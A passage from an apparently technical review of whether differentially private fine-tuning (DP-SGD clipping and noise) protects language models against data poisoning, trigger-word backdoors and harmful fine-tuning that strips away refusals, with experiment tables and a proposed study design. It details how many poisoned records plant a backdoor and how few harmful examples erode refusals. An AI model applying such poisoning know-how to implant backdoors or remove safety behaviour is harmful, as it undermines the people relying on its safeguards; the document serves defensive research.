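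Jagielski and colleagues, who designed poisons to withstand clipping, also measured how reliably an observer could tell from a finished model whether its training data had contained them. When the models started from random weights, tighter clipping made this much harder, and the clipping limit C mattered more than the amount of noise. But when every run started from the same weights and used no noise, the observer could always tell, at every limit tested on the clothing pictures. Full fine-tuning also starts from fixed weights, so clipping alone may hide an example's influence less well there than in models trained from random weights. However, this is a test of privacy, and a detectable change in a model isn't necessarily harmful.

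### How much the privacy guarantee explains

Several of these defences worked at settings where differential privacy guarantees almost nothing. Hong and colleagues didn't calculate ε. In their retraining test, each record had a 1% chance of entering a batch, training took 5,000 steps, and σ was 0.01. With these values, the earlier formula kq√T/σ gives a single poison a signal-to-noise ratio of up to 71. Differential privacy doesn't rule out any outcome at a ratio that high, but the attack's success rate with one poison still fell from 47% to 18%.

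The gap is larger in Xu and colleagues' film-review test. With batches of 32 and σ = 0.01, the 100 poisons could reach a combined ratio of more than 350 after one epoch, but this small amount of noise removed nearly the whole backdoor. The formula compares the poisons' push with the noise in only one direction. If C was 1, the noise at each step had a length of about 104 across all of BERT's 109 million parameters, while the clipped gradients in a batch could add up to at most 32. This much noise may have kept BERT from learning a rare pattern, although the privacy guarantee doesn't imply that it would.

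Razmi and colleagues' test with 10% of a class poisoned used about 500 poisons at ε = 2, far too many for group privacy to limit their effect. Oprea and Jagielski's private models had a much stronger guarantee. At ε = 0.5, the five poisoned copies could raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 12, yet these models did worse on the target than ordinary ones. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing how defences interact, also describes the evidence on DP-SGD and poisoning as dependent on the setting.

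Razmi and colleagues got their best results from PATE with its noise switched off, which removes its privacy guarantee. PATE trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the data and uses their votes to label examples for a final model. This resembles the partition voting behind some certificates. Discarding any example on which too few teachers agreed gave the most protection, because it removed many of the poisoned examples, and it hardly affected accuracy.

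The tests also included ALIBI, which adds noise to the training labels instead of the gradients. At ε = 2, with 10% of the class poisoned, it held the attack success rate to 1% or less and reached 89.53% accuracy, slightly above DP-SGD's. Its privacy guarantee is weaker than DP-SGD's because its ε covers only the labels. Applying ALIBI to refusals would be harder, because the "label" in a fine-tuning example is a whole written answer.

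## Tests on large language models

Few experiments have applied DP-SGD to a language model with billions of parameters and then tested its safety or its resistance to poisoning. In one, DP-SGD blocked a backdoor almost completely when the data contained 67 poisoned records, but gave no protection when it contained 3,367. In another, a chat model kept more of its refusals when it was fine-tuned on ordinary conversations with DP-SGD than without it. No one appears to have published a study that measures a chat model's refusals after DP-SGD fine-tuning on data with planted harmful examples.

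### A backdoor in a three-billion-parameter model

The backdoor experiment is in a later version of *Amulet*, the 2025 paper by Asim Waheed, Vasisht Duddu and Sebastian Szyller on their software library. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to classify short texts from film reviews as positive or negative, using the 67,349 labelled training examples in SST-2, a standard dataset for this task. They used LoRA with a rank of 8 and added a small classification layer, so the model chose between two labels instead of writing an answer.

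For the attack, they inserted a short nonsense word into some of the records and gave those records the label that the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of test reviews containing the word that the model then assigned to the attacker's label. They trained the model five times at each setting, and these are the averages:

| Poisoned records | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ε = 8 | Attack success, ε = 1 | Accuracy, ε = 8 | Accuracy, ε = 1 |
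|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (0.01%) | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 67 (0.1%) | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 673 (1%) | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 (5%) | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

Ordinary training on clean data gave 95.8% accuracy. DP-SGD lowered this by up to 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and up to 7.6 points at ε = 1.

With 67 poisoned records, DP-SGD at ε = 8 removed nearly the whole backdoor and lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. With 673 records it stopped about half of the attacks, and with 3,367 it stopped almost none. Six records were too few for a reliable attack even without a defence, with success rates from 2% to 34% in a parallel set of runs, depending on the random seed.

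Waheed and colleagues also tested ONION, a filter that deletes words a language model rates as unlikely in context. It kept the attack success rate at 7% to 8% for every number of poisoned records above and lowered accuracy by about two points. The number of poisoned records made no difference because the filter removed the trigger word itself. Harmful examples written in fluent language, with no trigger, would contain no unlikely words for such a filter to delete.

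### More protection than the guarantee promises

Waheed and colleagues point out that the results follow the pattern of the theorem by Ma, Zhu and Hsu, in which protection weakens as the number of poisoned records grows. But the protection at 67 records is much stronger than the theorem can explain.

DP-SGD resisted 67 poisoned records at both ε = 1 and ε = 8, many more than its privacy guarantee covers. Suppose that a private model trained on clean data would, on average, give the attacker's label to 1% of the reviews containing the trigger. By group privacy, four poisoned records at ε = 1 could raise that average to 55%, and five could raise it to 100%. At ε = 8, one record could raise it to 100%. The attack changed existing records, and if the guarantee counts each change as one removal and one addition, three records would be enough to reach 100% at ε = 1.

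The guarantee has to cover the worst records an attacker could devise, and these were probably far from the worst, because the attack was a standard one that wasn't adapted to clipping. The classifier tests by Jagielski and colleagues suggest that 67 records designed to survive clipping might have done more damage.

According to Waheed and colleagues, 67 poisoned records are a small set of outliers that clipping and noise can suppress, while 3,367 form a subpopulation with a shared gradient direction. But the 67 records also share a trigger and a label, so their gradients probably point in similar directions. The main difference between the two sets may be the size of their combined effect on the model's weights.

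The table suggests that the attack needed somewhere between 6 and 67 records for 50% success without a defence, and close to 673 with DP-SGD. By this rough estimate, DP-SGD multiplied the number needed by at least 10 and perhaps by as much as 110. This is a large increase for an attacker who can contribute only a few records, but it matters little to one who supplies the whole dataset.

The large dataset also helped. Many fine-tuning datasets have only a few thousand examples, and reaching the same ε with so few would generally reduce accuracy more.

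### Why ε = 1 and ε = 8 gave similar results

An ε of 8 allows each example far more influence than an ε of 1, but the attack success rates were close. Waheed and colleagues write that the smaller ε suppressed the backdoor more wherever DP-SGD had an effect. The averages lean that way, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. At 673 records, the average success rate was 50.2% at ε = 1 and 54.7% at ε = 8, with standard errors of 4.8 and 4.4 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

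Part of the apparent advantage of ε = 1 may also come from ordinary classification errors. With 67 poisoned records, that model mislabelled about 10% of clean reviews but gave the attacker's label to only 2% of reviews containing the trigger. Most of its errors were therefore probably reviews of the attacker's class that it assigned to the opposite class. This bias slightly lowers the attack success rate, even if the model is no better at resisting the backdoor.

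The two settings also differ less in noise than in ε. If δ = 10⁻⁵, a rough calculation suggests that ε = 1 needs about two to six times as much noise as ε = 8, depending on the batch size and the number of epochs. The paper doesn't report the batch size, number of epochs, clipping limit or noise multiplier.

Clipping could explain the rest. If both settings used the same clipping limit, they capped each poisoned gradient at the same length. The extra noise at ε = 1 would then have reduced accuracy by four to six points without adding much protection.

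A run with clipping and no noise would test this explanation, but *Amulet* doesn't include one. If such a run also kept the attack success rate near 3% at 67 records, noise would be unnecessary for this attack, and a provider could recover some of the lost accuracy by leaving it out. If the rate rose to nearly 99%, noise would be necessary, and even the smaller amount at ε = 8 would be enough. The earlier tests on small classifiers don't show which result is more likely, because clipping alone usually failed against several poisons, except at very tight limits.

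The clipping-only run would also need the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs as the private runs. People often choose different values for DP-SGD than for ordinary training, and these changes alone can weaken a backdoor.

### From sentiment labels to refusals

The experiment shows that DP-SGD can suppress a small backdoor in a model of realistic size. Waheed and colleagues used the model only to classify film reviews, and didn't test whether it would refuse harmful requests.

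Clipping may give refusals less protection. The nonsense word had no connection with the attacker's label, so the model had to learn a new association from a few dozen records. A chat model is already capable of answering harmful requests, so training it to comply may take a smaller change, which clipped gradients could still produce.

The benign data also differ, because every clean SST-2 record trained the classifier to judge a review by its content, which counteracts the backdoor at least indirectly, while an ordinary fine-tuning dataset may contain no refusals to counteract the harmful examples. However, clipping would weaken the harmful examples more if their first gradients were unusually long.

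### Refusals after private fine-tuning on chat summaries

The closest published test of refusals is a small experiment by Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues (2024) in *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations*, a paper mainly about the cost and quality of private training. They fine-tuned Mixtral-8x7B Instruct, a chat model with about 45 billion parameters, to summarize conversations from the SAMSum dataset, once with ordinary fine-tuning and once with private fine-tuning at ε = 8.

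They then gave each model 100 harmful requests, repeated 20 times, and had another model, Llama Guard, judge whether it complied. They did this with three different safety prompts (standing instructions to behave safely) and with none. The shares of harmful requests that the models complied with were:

| Safety prompt | Original model | After ordinary fine-tuning | After private fine-tuning, ε = 8 |
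|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1% | 38% | 9% |
| Mistral's | 0% | 30% | 5% |
| Llama's | 0% | 39% | 7% |
| None | 36% | 64% | 48% |

With a safety prompt, private fine-tuning avoided about four fifths of the increase in compliance with harmful requests, compared with a little over half without one. The private model refused at most 2 of 100 harmless requests, so it didn't achieve this by refusing everything.

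Hanke and colleagues chose SAMSum because some of its conversations contain cursing or harassment. They suggest that DP-SGD protected the model by limiting the influence of these unsafe examples. That is possible, but the experiment doesn't show that the unsafe conversations caused the damage. Nobody planted harmful examples in the data, and harmless data can weaken refusals too. Ordinary fine-tuning on SAMSum without the unsafe conversations would help settle the question. If refusals still eroded, something other than those conversations would have to be the cause.

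The privacy guarantee doesn't explain the result either. The table compares private training with ordinary training and with the original model, and the guarantee covers neither comparison.

The private model may have kept its refusals simply because training changed it less. Hanke and colleagues report no test of clipping alone and no ordinary model trained to match the private model's summary quality. For private LoRA training on SAMSum, they used a clipping limit of 0.1 and 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0008. If the ordinary run used the same number of epochs and learning rate, gentler training without any per-example limit might also have preserved many refusals.

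They describe only one fine-tuning run of each kind. The gaps of 25 to 32 points with safety prompts are at least about as large as the biggest difference that Cao and colleagues found between random seeds, so they are probably not due to chance alone. The gap of 16 points without a prompt is less certain.

Another experiment with private chat models provides little evidence about refusals. *PrivMedChat* (2026) reports that medical chat models gave harmful advice in 0.2% to 0.8% of cases after private training, compared with 0.2% to 1.2% without privacy. These rates are so low that a protective effect would have been hard to detect, and giving dangerous medical advice is a different failure from agreeing to a harmful request.

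### What other studies leave untested

Studies of defences have mostly looked at methods other than limiting each example's influence. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared five changes to the training process intended to prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task causes harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. None of the five was per-example clipping or DP-SGD.

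Two attack papers from 2026 tested DP-SGD on language models, but their attacks stole secrets from the training data and didn't target refusals. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that DP-SGD at ε = 4 stopped the attack completely but removed more than half of the model's gain on its task. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) found that DP-SGD stopped the model from writing out a secret, but a second form of the attack could still recover the secret at privacy settings that left the model usable.

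### An experiment to fill the gap

A direct test would fine-tune a chat model on a benign task, add a varying number of harmful examples, and compare these training methods:

| Training method | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Measures the damage without a defence |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with a low learning rate | Tests whether smaller steps alone give the same protection |
| Per-example clipping without noise | Measures the effect of limiting each example |
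| Noise without clipping | Measures the effect of random disturbance |
| DP-SGD at ε = 8 and ε = 1 | Measures clipping and noise together, at two strengths |

The low learning rate matters because it can be a strong defence without any per-example limit. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Lowering the learning rate to 3% of its original value removed 76.5% of this misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. They also saved copies of open models during training. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, an earlier copy had learned at least 90% of the task without significant misalignment.

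*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports a similar effect after fine-tuning on benign data, though it measured harmfulness rather than refusals. Harmfulness rose as the learning rate increased above 0.00005, then levelled off. If clipping protects refusals no better than a low learning rate does, the protection doesn't come from limiting each example's influence.

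Noise also needs a separate test. *Panacea* (2025) found that adding noise to a model's weights after harmful fine-tuning made its answers less harmful. DP-SGD adds noise during training instead, but this might have a similar effect. The noise-only runs should use noise of the same absolute size as the DP-SGD runs.

Adam partly undoes clipping, but less so when DP-SGD adds noise, so the optimizer could distort the comparison between clipping alone and DP-SGD. Clipping alone might look worse for a reason unrelated to the noise's direct effect on the harmful examples. Repeating a few runs with plain gradient descent would show whether this happens.

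#### The number of harmful examples

Tests should vary the number of harmful examples, k, from 1 to 1,000 (for instance 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000) in a dataset of 10,000. Undefended models usually fail in the lower part of this range. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a backdoor that made models agree to harmful requests formed at about 20 to 50 poisoned examples, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000. The range should extend to 1,000 because DP-SGD's protection in *Amulet* failed only gradually between 67 and 3,367 records.

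Runs with no harmful examples are just as important. They would show how much the benign data and the noise weaken refusals by themselves.

Tests that vary k should keep the total number of examples and training steps the same. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) mixed harmful and harmless examples in a fixed proportion and varied the dataset's size. As the dataset grew from 1,000 to 2,500 examples, the share of harmful answers after ordinary fine-tuning rose from 16% to 63%. The larger datasets contained more harmful examples but probably also required more training steps, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the rise.

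The harmful examples should be tested in two versions. The first would pair plain harmful requests with compliant answers, which cause a general loss of refusals. The second would add a trigger to the requests. DP-SGD may work better against the trigger, as it did in the film-review test, so separate runs are needed to find out whether it also protects ordinary refusals.

#### Measuring safety and task accuracy together

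A defence that prevents a model from learning anything will preserve its refusals. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) shows why researchers should report task accuracy alongside safety. SafeLoRA, a version of LoRA designed to preserve safety, made two Llama models safer on four datasets but consistently lowered their accuracy. A fair comparison would save each model at several points during training and compare compliance with harmful requests between copies with the same task accuracy.

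To show whether a defence blocks useful learning, a test must use a task that the original model can't already do well. Film reviews are a poor choice. Hanke and colleagues list an accuracy of 92.4% on SST-2 for GPT-3 Davinci without fine-tuning, higher than that of the ε = 1 models in *Amulet*. Trec, which involves sorting questions into six types, leaves more room for learning. The same GPT-3 model scored only 51.8% on it, while private LoRA training at ε = 8 brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 96.8%.

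The harmful score is a standard measure of refusals. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, it is the share of harmful answers to 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of safety test questions, as judged by a trained classifier. Researchers routinely measure it alongside task accuracy. In a harmful fine-tuning test in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025), ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on SST-2 gave 94.5% accuracy and a harmful score of 48%. On GSM8K, the harmful score was 56%. Adding DP-SGD to such a test would require little new equipment or data.

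The experiment should also record the length of each example's gradient before clipping. If harmful examples don't produce longer gradients than benign ones, any protection from clipping must come from smaller training steps overall.

#### Cost and possible results

The design combines six training methods (counting the two DP-SGD settings separately), eight values of k including zero, and five random seeds, so it needs 240 runs for each version of the harmful examples. Hanke and colleagues estimated in 2024 that one private LoRA run on SST-2 cost $27.60 for an 8-billion-parameter model. At that price, the 240 runs would cost about $6,600, not counting the time needed to choose good settings for each method.

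The case for per-example limits would be strong if clipping alone kept compliance with harmful requests low after training on 10 to 100 harmful examples, and did so better than a low learning rate at the same task accuracy. If only DP-SGD achieved this, noise would also be necessary, and comparing the ε = 8 and ε = 1 runs would show how much. If the low learning rate worked equally well, providers could get the same protection from a much simpler change. If every method failed with only about ten harmful examples, the success against 67 poisoned film reviews would not carry over to refusals.

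## Memorizing an example and learning a behaviour from it

A model can learn a behaviour from a group of examples without memorizing any of them. Researchers have repeatedly found that private fine-tuning makes language models reveal much less of their training data. But this doesn't show that private fine-tuning preserves refusals, because a model may learn to comply from what many harmful examples have in common.

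### Fifty secrets and fifty harmful answers

A provider might fine-tune separate models on two datasets, using DP-SGD at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Each dataset has 10,000 ordinary examples and 50 extra ones. Each extra example contains a different person's password in dataset A and answers a different harmful request in dataset B.

Each password appears in only one example, so the guarantee for one example covers it. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a particular password out of a model that never saw it. Training on the password can raise this chance to at most about 13 in a million. Across all 50 passwords, the attacker would get at most about one password for every 1,600 models. Adding more unrelated passwords wouldn't weaken the protection of any single password. Even at ε = 8, the chance for each password would stay at about 0.3% or less, because it started at one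 in a million.

In dataset B, removing one harmful answer leaves 49 others that teach the model to comply. Only the group guarantee covers the combined effect of all 50 answers, and at ε = 1 it rules out nothing for a group that large.

The one-example guarantee still limits how much the model can memorize the exact wording of each harmful answer. The model trained on dataset B might therefore be unable to recite any of the 50 answers but still comply with new harmful requests.

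The protection depends on how many examples contain the same information. If all 50 extra examples in dataset A contained the same password, only the group guarantee would protect that password.

### Memorization after private fine-tuning

Researchers often test memorization with membership inference, an attack that tries to distinguish training examples from similar texts the model never saw. They report its success as an AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training example above a random unseen text. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

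Other tests plant an invented secret in the training data and check how highly the model ranks it among a set C of candidate texts. The score is called exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |C| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

With 1,000 candidates, exposure is about 10 if the secret ranks first and averages about 1.4 if the ranking is random.

In *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, Du, Liu and Cao (2025) used both tests on GPT-2 models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Without private training, full fine-tuning and LoRA gave the highest possible exposure, and the models could write out the planted code. Private training at ε = 50 sharply reduced exposure, and smaller values of ε reduced it only a little further. In the membership test, which used 10,000 news articles, private training lowered the AUC for full fine-tuning from 0.978 to about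 0.58.

An ε of 50 guarantees practically nothing, so the protection must have come from something the guarantee doesn't measure. The private models were also worse at predicting new text, so they may have memorized less partly because they learned less. Two other methods in the study, prefix-tuning and P-tuning, train small added inputs and leave the model's own weights fixed. Their AUC was only about 0.6 even without private training.

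Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tried ten membership attacks on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct after LoRA training with DP-SGD. At ε values of 10, 50 and 100, every attack scored between 0.50 and 0.54. Their best attack reached 0.94 on medical conversations after ordinary fine-tuning, but on a larger model with three billion parameters. Without results from ordinary fine-tuning of the smaller model, we can't tell how much of the difference came from DP-SGD and how much from training for only three epochs at a low learning rate.

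Stronger attacks find more. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, attacked Pythia 1B, a model whose original training data are public. Their strongest attacker could train a second model in the same way on similar data and compare the two. These are the average AUC scores:

| Fine-tuning data and method | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
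|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike the original training data, four methods | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Unlike the original training data, LoRA only | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Like the original training data, four methods | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Like the original training data, LoRA only | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

At ε = 8, the attack still worked fairly well, especially on text that resembled the original training data. A weaker attacker, who could compare the fine-tuned model only with the public original, averaged 0.51 to 0.55 at the same ε, so a low score may mean only that the attack was weak.

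Marek and colleagues conclude that practical protection needs a very small ε, such as below 0.1. But their results at ε = 0.1 are hard to interpret. Swapping a training example for an unseen text removes one example and adds another, so a correct guarantee at this ε should keep the AUC below about 0.55 if the training and unseen texts come from the same source. The average AUCs of 0.61 and 0.64 are higher, so they probably reflect something besides memorizing single examples, such as differences between the two sets of texts.

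The closest experiment to dataset A is in *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers added random ten-character codes to hospital records, each code in a single record. Their method, which adjusts clipping and noise during training, resisted extraction at least as well as seven other methods. All seven were also private, so the comparison doesn't show how much privacy helped.

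### Secrets that appear in several records

Some memorization tests measure what a model learns from a small group of examples rather than from one. Du and colleagues used about 92 copies of their planted code, which made up 0.25% of the 36,718 training examples. At ε = 50, the group guarantee for 92 copies is too weak to be useful, yet DP-SGD still greatly reduced exposure. This is evidence that DP-SGD can suppress information shared by dozens of examples.

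Other experiments show that the result depends on the training settings. In *Empirical Privacy Variance* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), Llama-2-7b learned about fictional authors from 14,400 questions and answers. Hu and colleagues asked the model which genre each of 52 authors wrote in, and counted a success if the right genre appeared in any of ten answers. The original model succeeded for 13.5% of the authors.

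Hu and colleagues trained the model at ε = 8 with many combinations of batch size, learning rate and number of steps, adjusting the noise each time to keep ε the same. Some of the models revealed the genre of more than 80% of the authors, while others revealed little about them. The researchers kept only models with at least 90% of the best improvement in predicting new text, so both kinds were useful.

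Each author's genre appeared in about four of the original records on average, and adding three paraphrases of every record raised this to about 15. The guarantee at ε = 8 covers one record, so both outcomes are consistent with it. Higher learning rates, more steps and larger batches all increased memorization. The learning rate, which doesn't affect ε, had the strongest effect.

Private models with the same ε might differ as much in their refusals. If a provider raises the learning rate to recover accuracy under DP-SGD, the model could also learn more easily from a few harmful examples to comply with harmful requests, even though ε stays the same.

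### Why protection against memorization may not preserve refusals

The argument against relying on differential privacy to protect refusals has three premises:

1. Differential privacy lets a model learn what many examples share.
2. Harmful examples share a lesson, which is to comply.
3. Removing refusals takes only a small change inside the model, so the shared lesson doesn't have to be strong.

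If all three are true, DP-SGD could prevent a model from memorizing any harmful answer yet still let the model learn to stop refusing. The argument is strong when there are many harmful examples but weaker when there are only a few.

#### How many examples make a shared pattern

Private training lets models learn general patterns. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites earlier work in which private fine-tuning kept performance competitive when it used LoRA and well-chosen settings. The private models that Marek and colleagues trained also improved on their tasks. But those models learned their tasks from thousands of examples, while a harmful fine-tuning attack may use only ten.

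A calculation shows how much the number matters. If we again treat a whole run as one draw of normal noise, ε and δ together determine the largest signal-to-noise ratio that one example can have. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the ratios for examples that all push in the same direction are roughly:

| Harmful examples | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 17 |
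| 50 | 1.6 | 13 | 83 |

At ε = 0.1, the noise would largely hide ten harmful examples. At ε = 1, it would hide about three, and at ε = 8, even one could stand out. In this worst case, ten examples are enough to count as a pattern at the ε values that most language-model experiments use.

Real groups of examples can be much easier to hide than the worst case suggests. The 67 poisoned film reviews in *Amulet* could have reached a ratio of about 110 at ε = 8, but DP-SGD blocked nearly the whole backdoor. Du and colleagues' 92 copies could have reached a ratio of several hundred at ε = 50. Both groups' gradients were probably shorter than the clipping limit for much of the training, or pointed in less similar directions than the worst case assumes. The first premise is therefore true of thousands of examples, but the experiments don't support it for a few dozen that teach something arbitrary,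 such as a code or a trigger word.

#### What harmful examples have in common

Strong evidence indicates that different harmful examples teach a model the same behaviour. The models that Qi and colleagues trained complied with harmful requests they had not been trained on. So did the models in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, which kept its harmful training and test prompts separate.

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of safety to the direction in which training changes the model's behaviour, from caution toward ordinary answering, and distinguishes this direction from the content of the training instructions. On this account, examples about unrelated subjects can all move the model from caution toward answering.

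Examples may share only a fraction of what each one teaches. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found that each had its own pattern of internal activity. Refusals for safety reasons resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of tasks the model couldn't do. But strengthening or weakening any of these patterns had much the same effect on how readily the model refused. The paper's explanation is that all refusals share a core set of features, while other features affect the style of particular kinds of refusal.

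Noise can hide individual harmful answers without hiding the behaviour they share, even when their gradients only partly overlap. Suppose that 50 harmful answers have gradients of full clipped length, and that 30% of this length points in a common direction toward compliance. At ε = 1, the common part has a signal-to-noise ratio of 50 × 0.3 × 0.27, or about 4, while the part unique to each answer has a ratio of about 0.26.

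#### How small a change removes refusals

The idea that refusal depends on something small inside the model comes largely from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. A model's internal activity at any point is a list of numbers, so the difference between its average activity on harmful and harmless requests gives a direction. In each model, they found one such direction that largely controlled refusal. Suppressing it stopped the model from refusing most harmful requests, and strengthening it made the model refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga.

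Later studies found that refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified groups of up to five independent directions that control refusal in every model tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that several components of refusal remained after the researchers removed one direction. Even five directions are very few compared with the thousands of numbers in a model's internal activity, so refusal still appears to depend on a small part of it.

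Fine-tuning seems to affect this part quickly. *RefusalGuard* tracked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it was trained on ten harmful examples. As training went on, harmful requests activated the refusal directions less and less, the directions shifted, and the attack success rate rose. The paper argues that general forgetting can't fully explain this.

Cao and colleagues found a similar change in models trained on benign data. The separation between harmful and harmless requests was intact at the end of the request. But just before the answer began, it had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in models that kept their refusals. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, about half the separation was gone after 25 of the 200 steps. Defences that constrain the first words of an answer act close to where this change appears.

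These results don't prove that the weights need to change only slightly. Arditi and colleagues suppressed the direction they identified throughout the network, and changing activity along one direction may require changes to many weights. Internal activity also changed a lot in the models that kept refusing, so the direction of the change seems to matter more than its size.

DP-SGD wouldn't necessarily fail even if a small change to the model could remove refusals. If a shift smaller than the noise could remove them, the noise alone would do so in many runs. In the single private run by Hanke and colleagues, most refusals survived the noise when the model had a safety prompt. If that is typical, refusals would probably also survive a shift from harmful examples that was much smaller than the noise. The fragility of refusals is therefore mainly a problem once the harmful examples' combined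 shift is larger than the noise.

### What would show that lost refusals depend on memorization

Most of the evidence suggests that models lose their refusals by learning a general behaviour, but no one appears to have measured memorization and compliance together in privately trained chat models. Several experiments could show whether memorizing particular examples matters.

The simplest experiment would remove one harmful example at a time and retrain the model. Suppose that only one of 50 examples concerns fraud. If the model refuses fraud requests when trained without that example, its compliance depended on it. If the model still complies, the other 49 examples were enough to cause compliance. Each version would need to be trained with several random seeds.

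Researchers could also compare fine-tuning on 50 copies of one harmful answer with fine-tuning on 50 different harmful answers. The copies should be easier to memorize, while the different answers should be more likely to teach the model a general rule. If the copies made the model comply with more new harmful requests, memorization would look more important.

A third experiment could use Hu and colleagues' method. Researchers would train many private models at the same ε with different settings, then measure how well each has memorized the harmful answers and how often it complies with new harmful requests. Models that memorized almost none of the answers but complied with most requests would show that memorization isn't necessary for compliance. If memorization and compliance rose together, the cause would still be uncertain, because a higher learning rate could increase both. Removing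 the memorized wording from a model after training would help identify the cause. If the model's refusals returned while its other skills stayed the same, the memorized answers probably contributed to its compliance.

Backdoors may depend more on memorization than a general loss of refusals does, because the model has to store an arbitrary link between a trigger and a behaviour, much as it stores a repeated secret. DP-SGD suppressed the trigger in 67 film reviews and the code in 92 copies, so it may also suppress a trigger that switches off refusals.

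## What the limits cost in accuracy, truthfulness and safety training

Clipping and noise suppress whatever only a few examples teach, whether that is a planted trigger or a fact the customer wants the model to learn. Models lose little accuracy on tasks they could almost do before fine-tuning, but much more on tasks that require new knowledge or skills. Refusal examples a provider adds to protect the model can also lose influence.

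### Where the cost comes from

Clipping keeps the direction of each gradient but can change the direction of their average. Suppose that nine of the ten examples in a batch have gradients of length 1 that point the same way, while the tenth has a gradient of length 9 in a perpendicular direction. Without clipping, each direction contributes 0.9 to the average. With C = 1, the nine similar examples still contribute 0.9 together, but the rare example contributes only 0.1. This bias doesn't cancel out over many steps as noise largely does.

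Limiting each example's influence can reduce what a model learns from a harmful example, but also from the only case of a rare disease in a medical dataset. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) measured how much of each class's gradient remained after clipping in image classifiers, and found that too low a limit suppressed the learning of some classes. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025), on the models behind the SwiftKey phone keyboard, tested clipping without added noise and found that limits below 0.001 harmed training, while raising the limit above 0.1 helped little.

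How much the noise harms training depends on how many parameters the provider trains, because the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of that number. For RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million parameters, the noise has a length of roughly 11,000σC, while the sum of the clipped gradients in a batch of 32 has a length of at most 32C.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, tried to avoid most of this noise. They looked for the few directions in which fine-tuning moves the parameters most, then trained and added noise only along those. With 32 directions, the noise has a length of about 6σC. They tested RoBERTa-base on SST-2 film reviews and on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither:

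| Training method | SST-2 accuracy | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 95.1% | 87.8% |
| DP-SGD on all parameters, ε = 4 | 75.9% | 33.5% |
| DP-SGD with LoRA, ε = 4 | 88.8% | 43.3% |
| Few directions, apparently found without noise, ε = 4 | 93.2% | 86.8% |
| Few directions, found with noise, total ε = 4 | 78.9% | 35.8% |

The small losses in the fourth row seem to depend on a trial run without noise. If that run used the private data, the whole procedure lacks the stated guarantee. When Zheng and colleagues made the trial run private too, MNLI accuracy fell almost to chance. A provider could instead take the directions from a similar public dataset. Directions from another collection of film reviews gave 90.1% accuracy on SST-2.

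The two DP-SGD rows probably overstate the usual loss, because a batch size of 32 is small for private training. The SwiftKey models did better with batches of 2,048 and 4,096 than with smaller ones. *Amulet*'s Llama model lost at most two points on SST-2 at ε = 8.

### Mathematics, facts and medical answers

Private training can remove most of a model's accuracy on a harder task. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 problems from the MATH dataset and tested it on the 500 problems in MATH500. The model solved 14.0% of them after ordinary fine-tuning, but with DP-SGD it solved 1.2% at ε = 4, 2.2% at ε = 8 and 4.6% at ε = 100.

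An ε of 100 gives practically no privacy guarantee, but the model still lost two thirds of its accuracy. Clipping or the training settings may therefore have contributed as well as noise, though there was no run with clipping alone. The comparison doesn't include the model's score before fine-tuning, so the loss could mean that private training failed to teach new skills or that it damaged existing ones. The experiment was part of research on stealing training data, and the model already contained a backdoor for that purpose.

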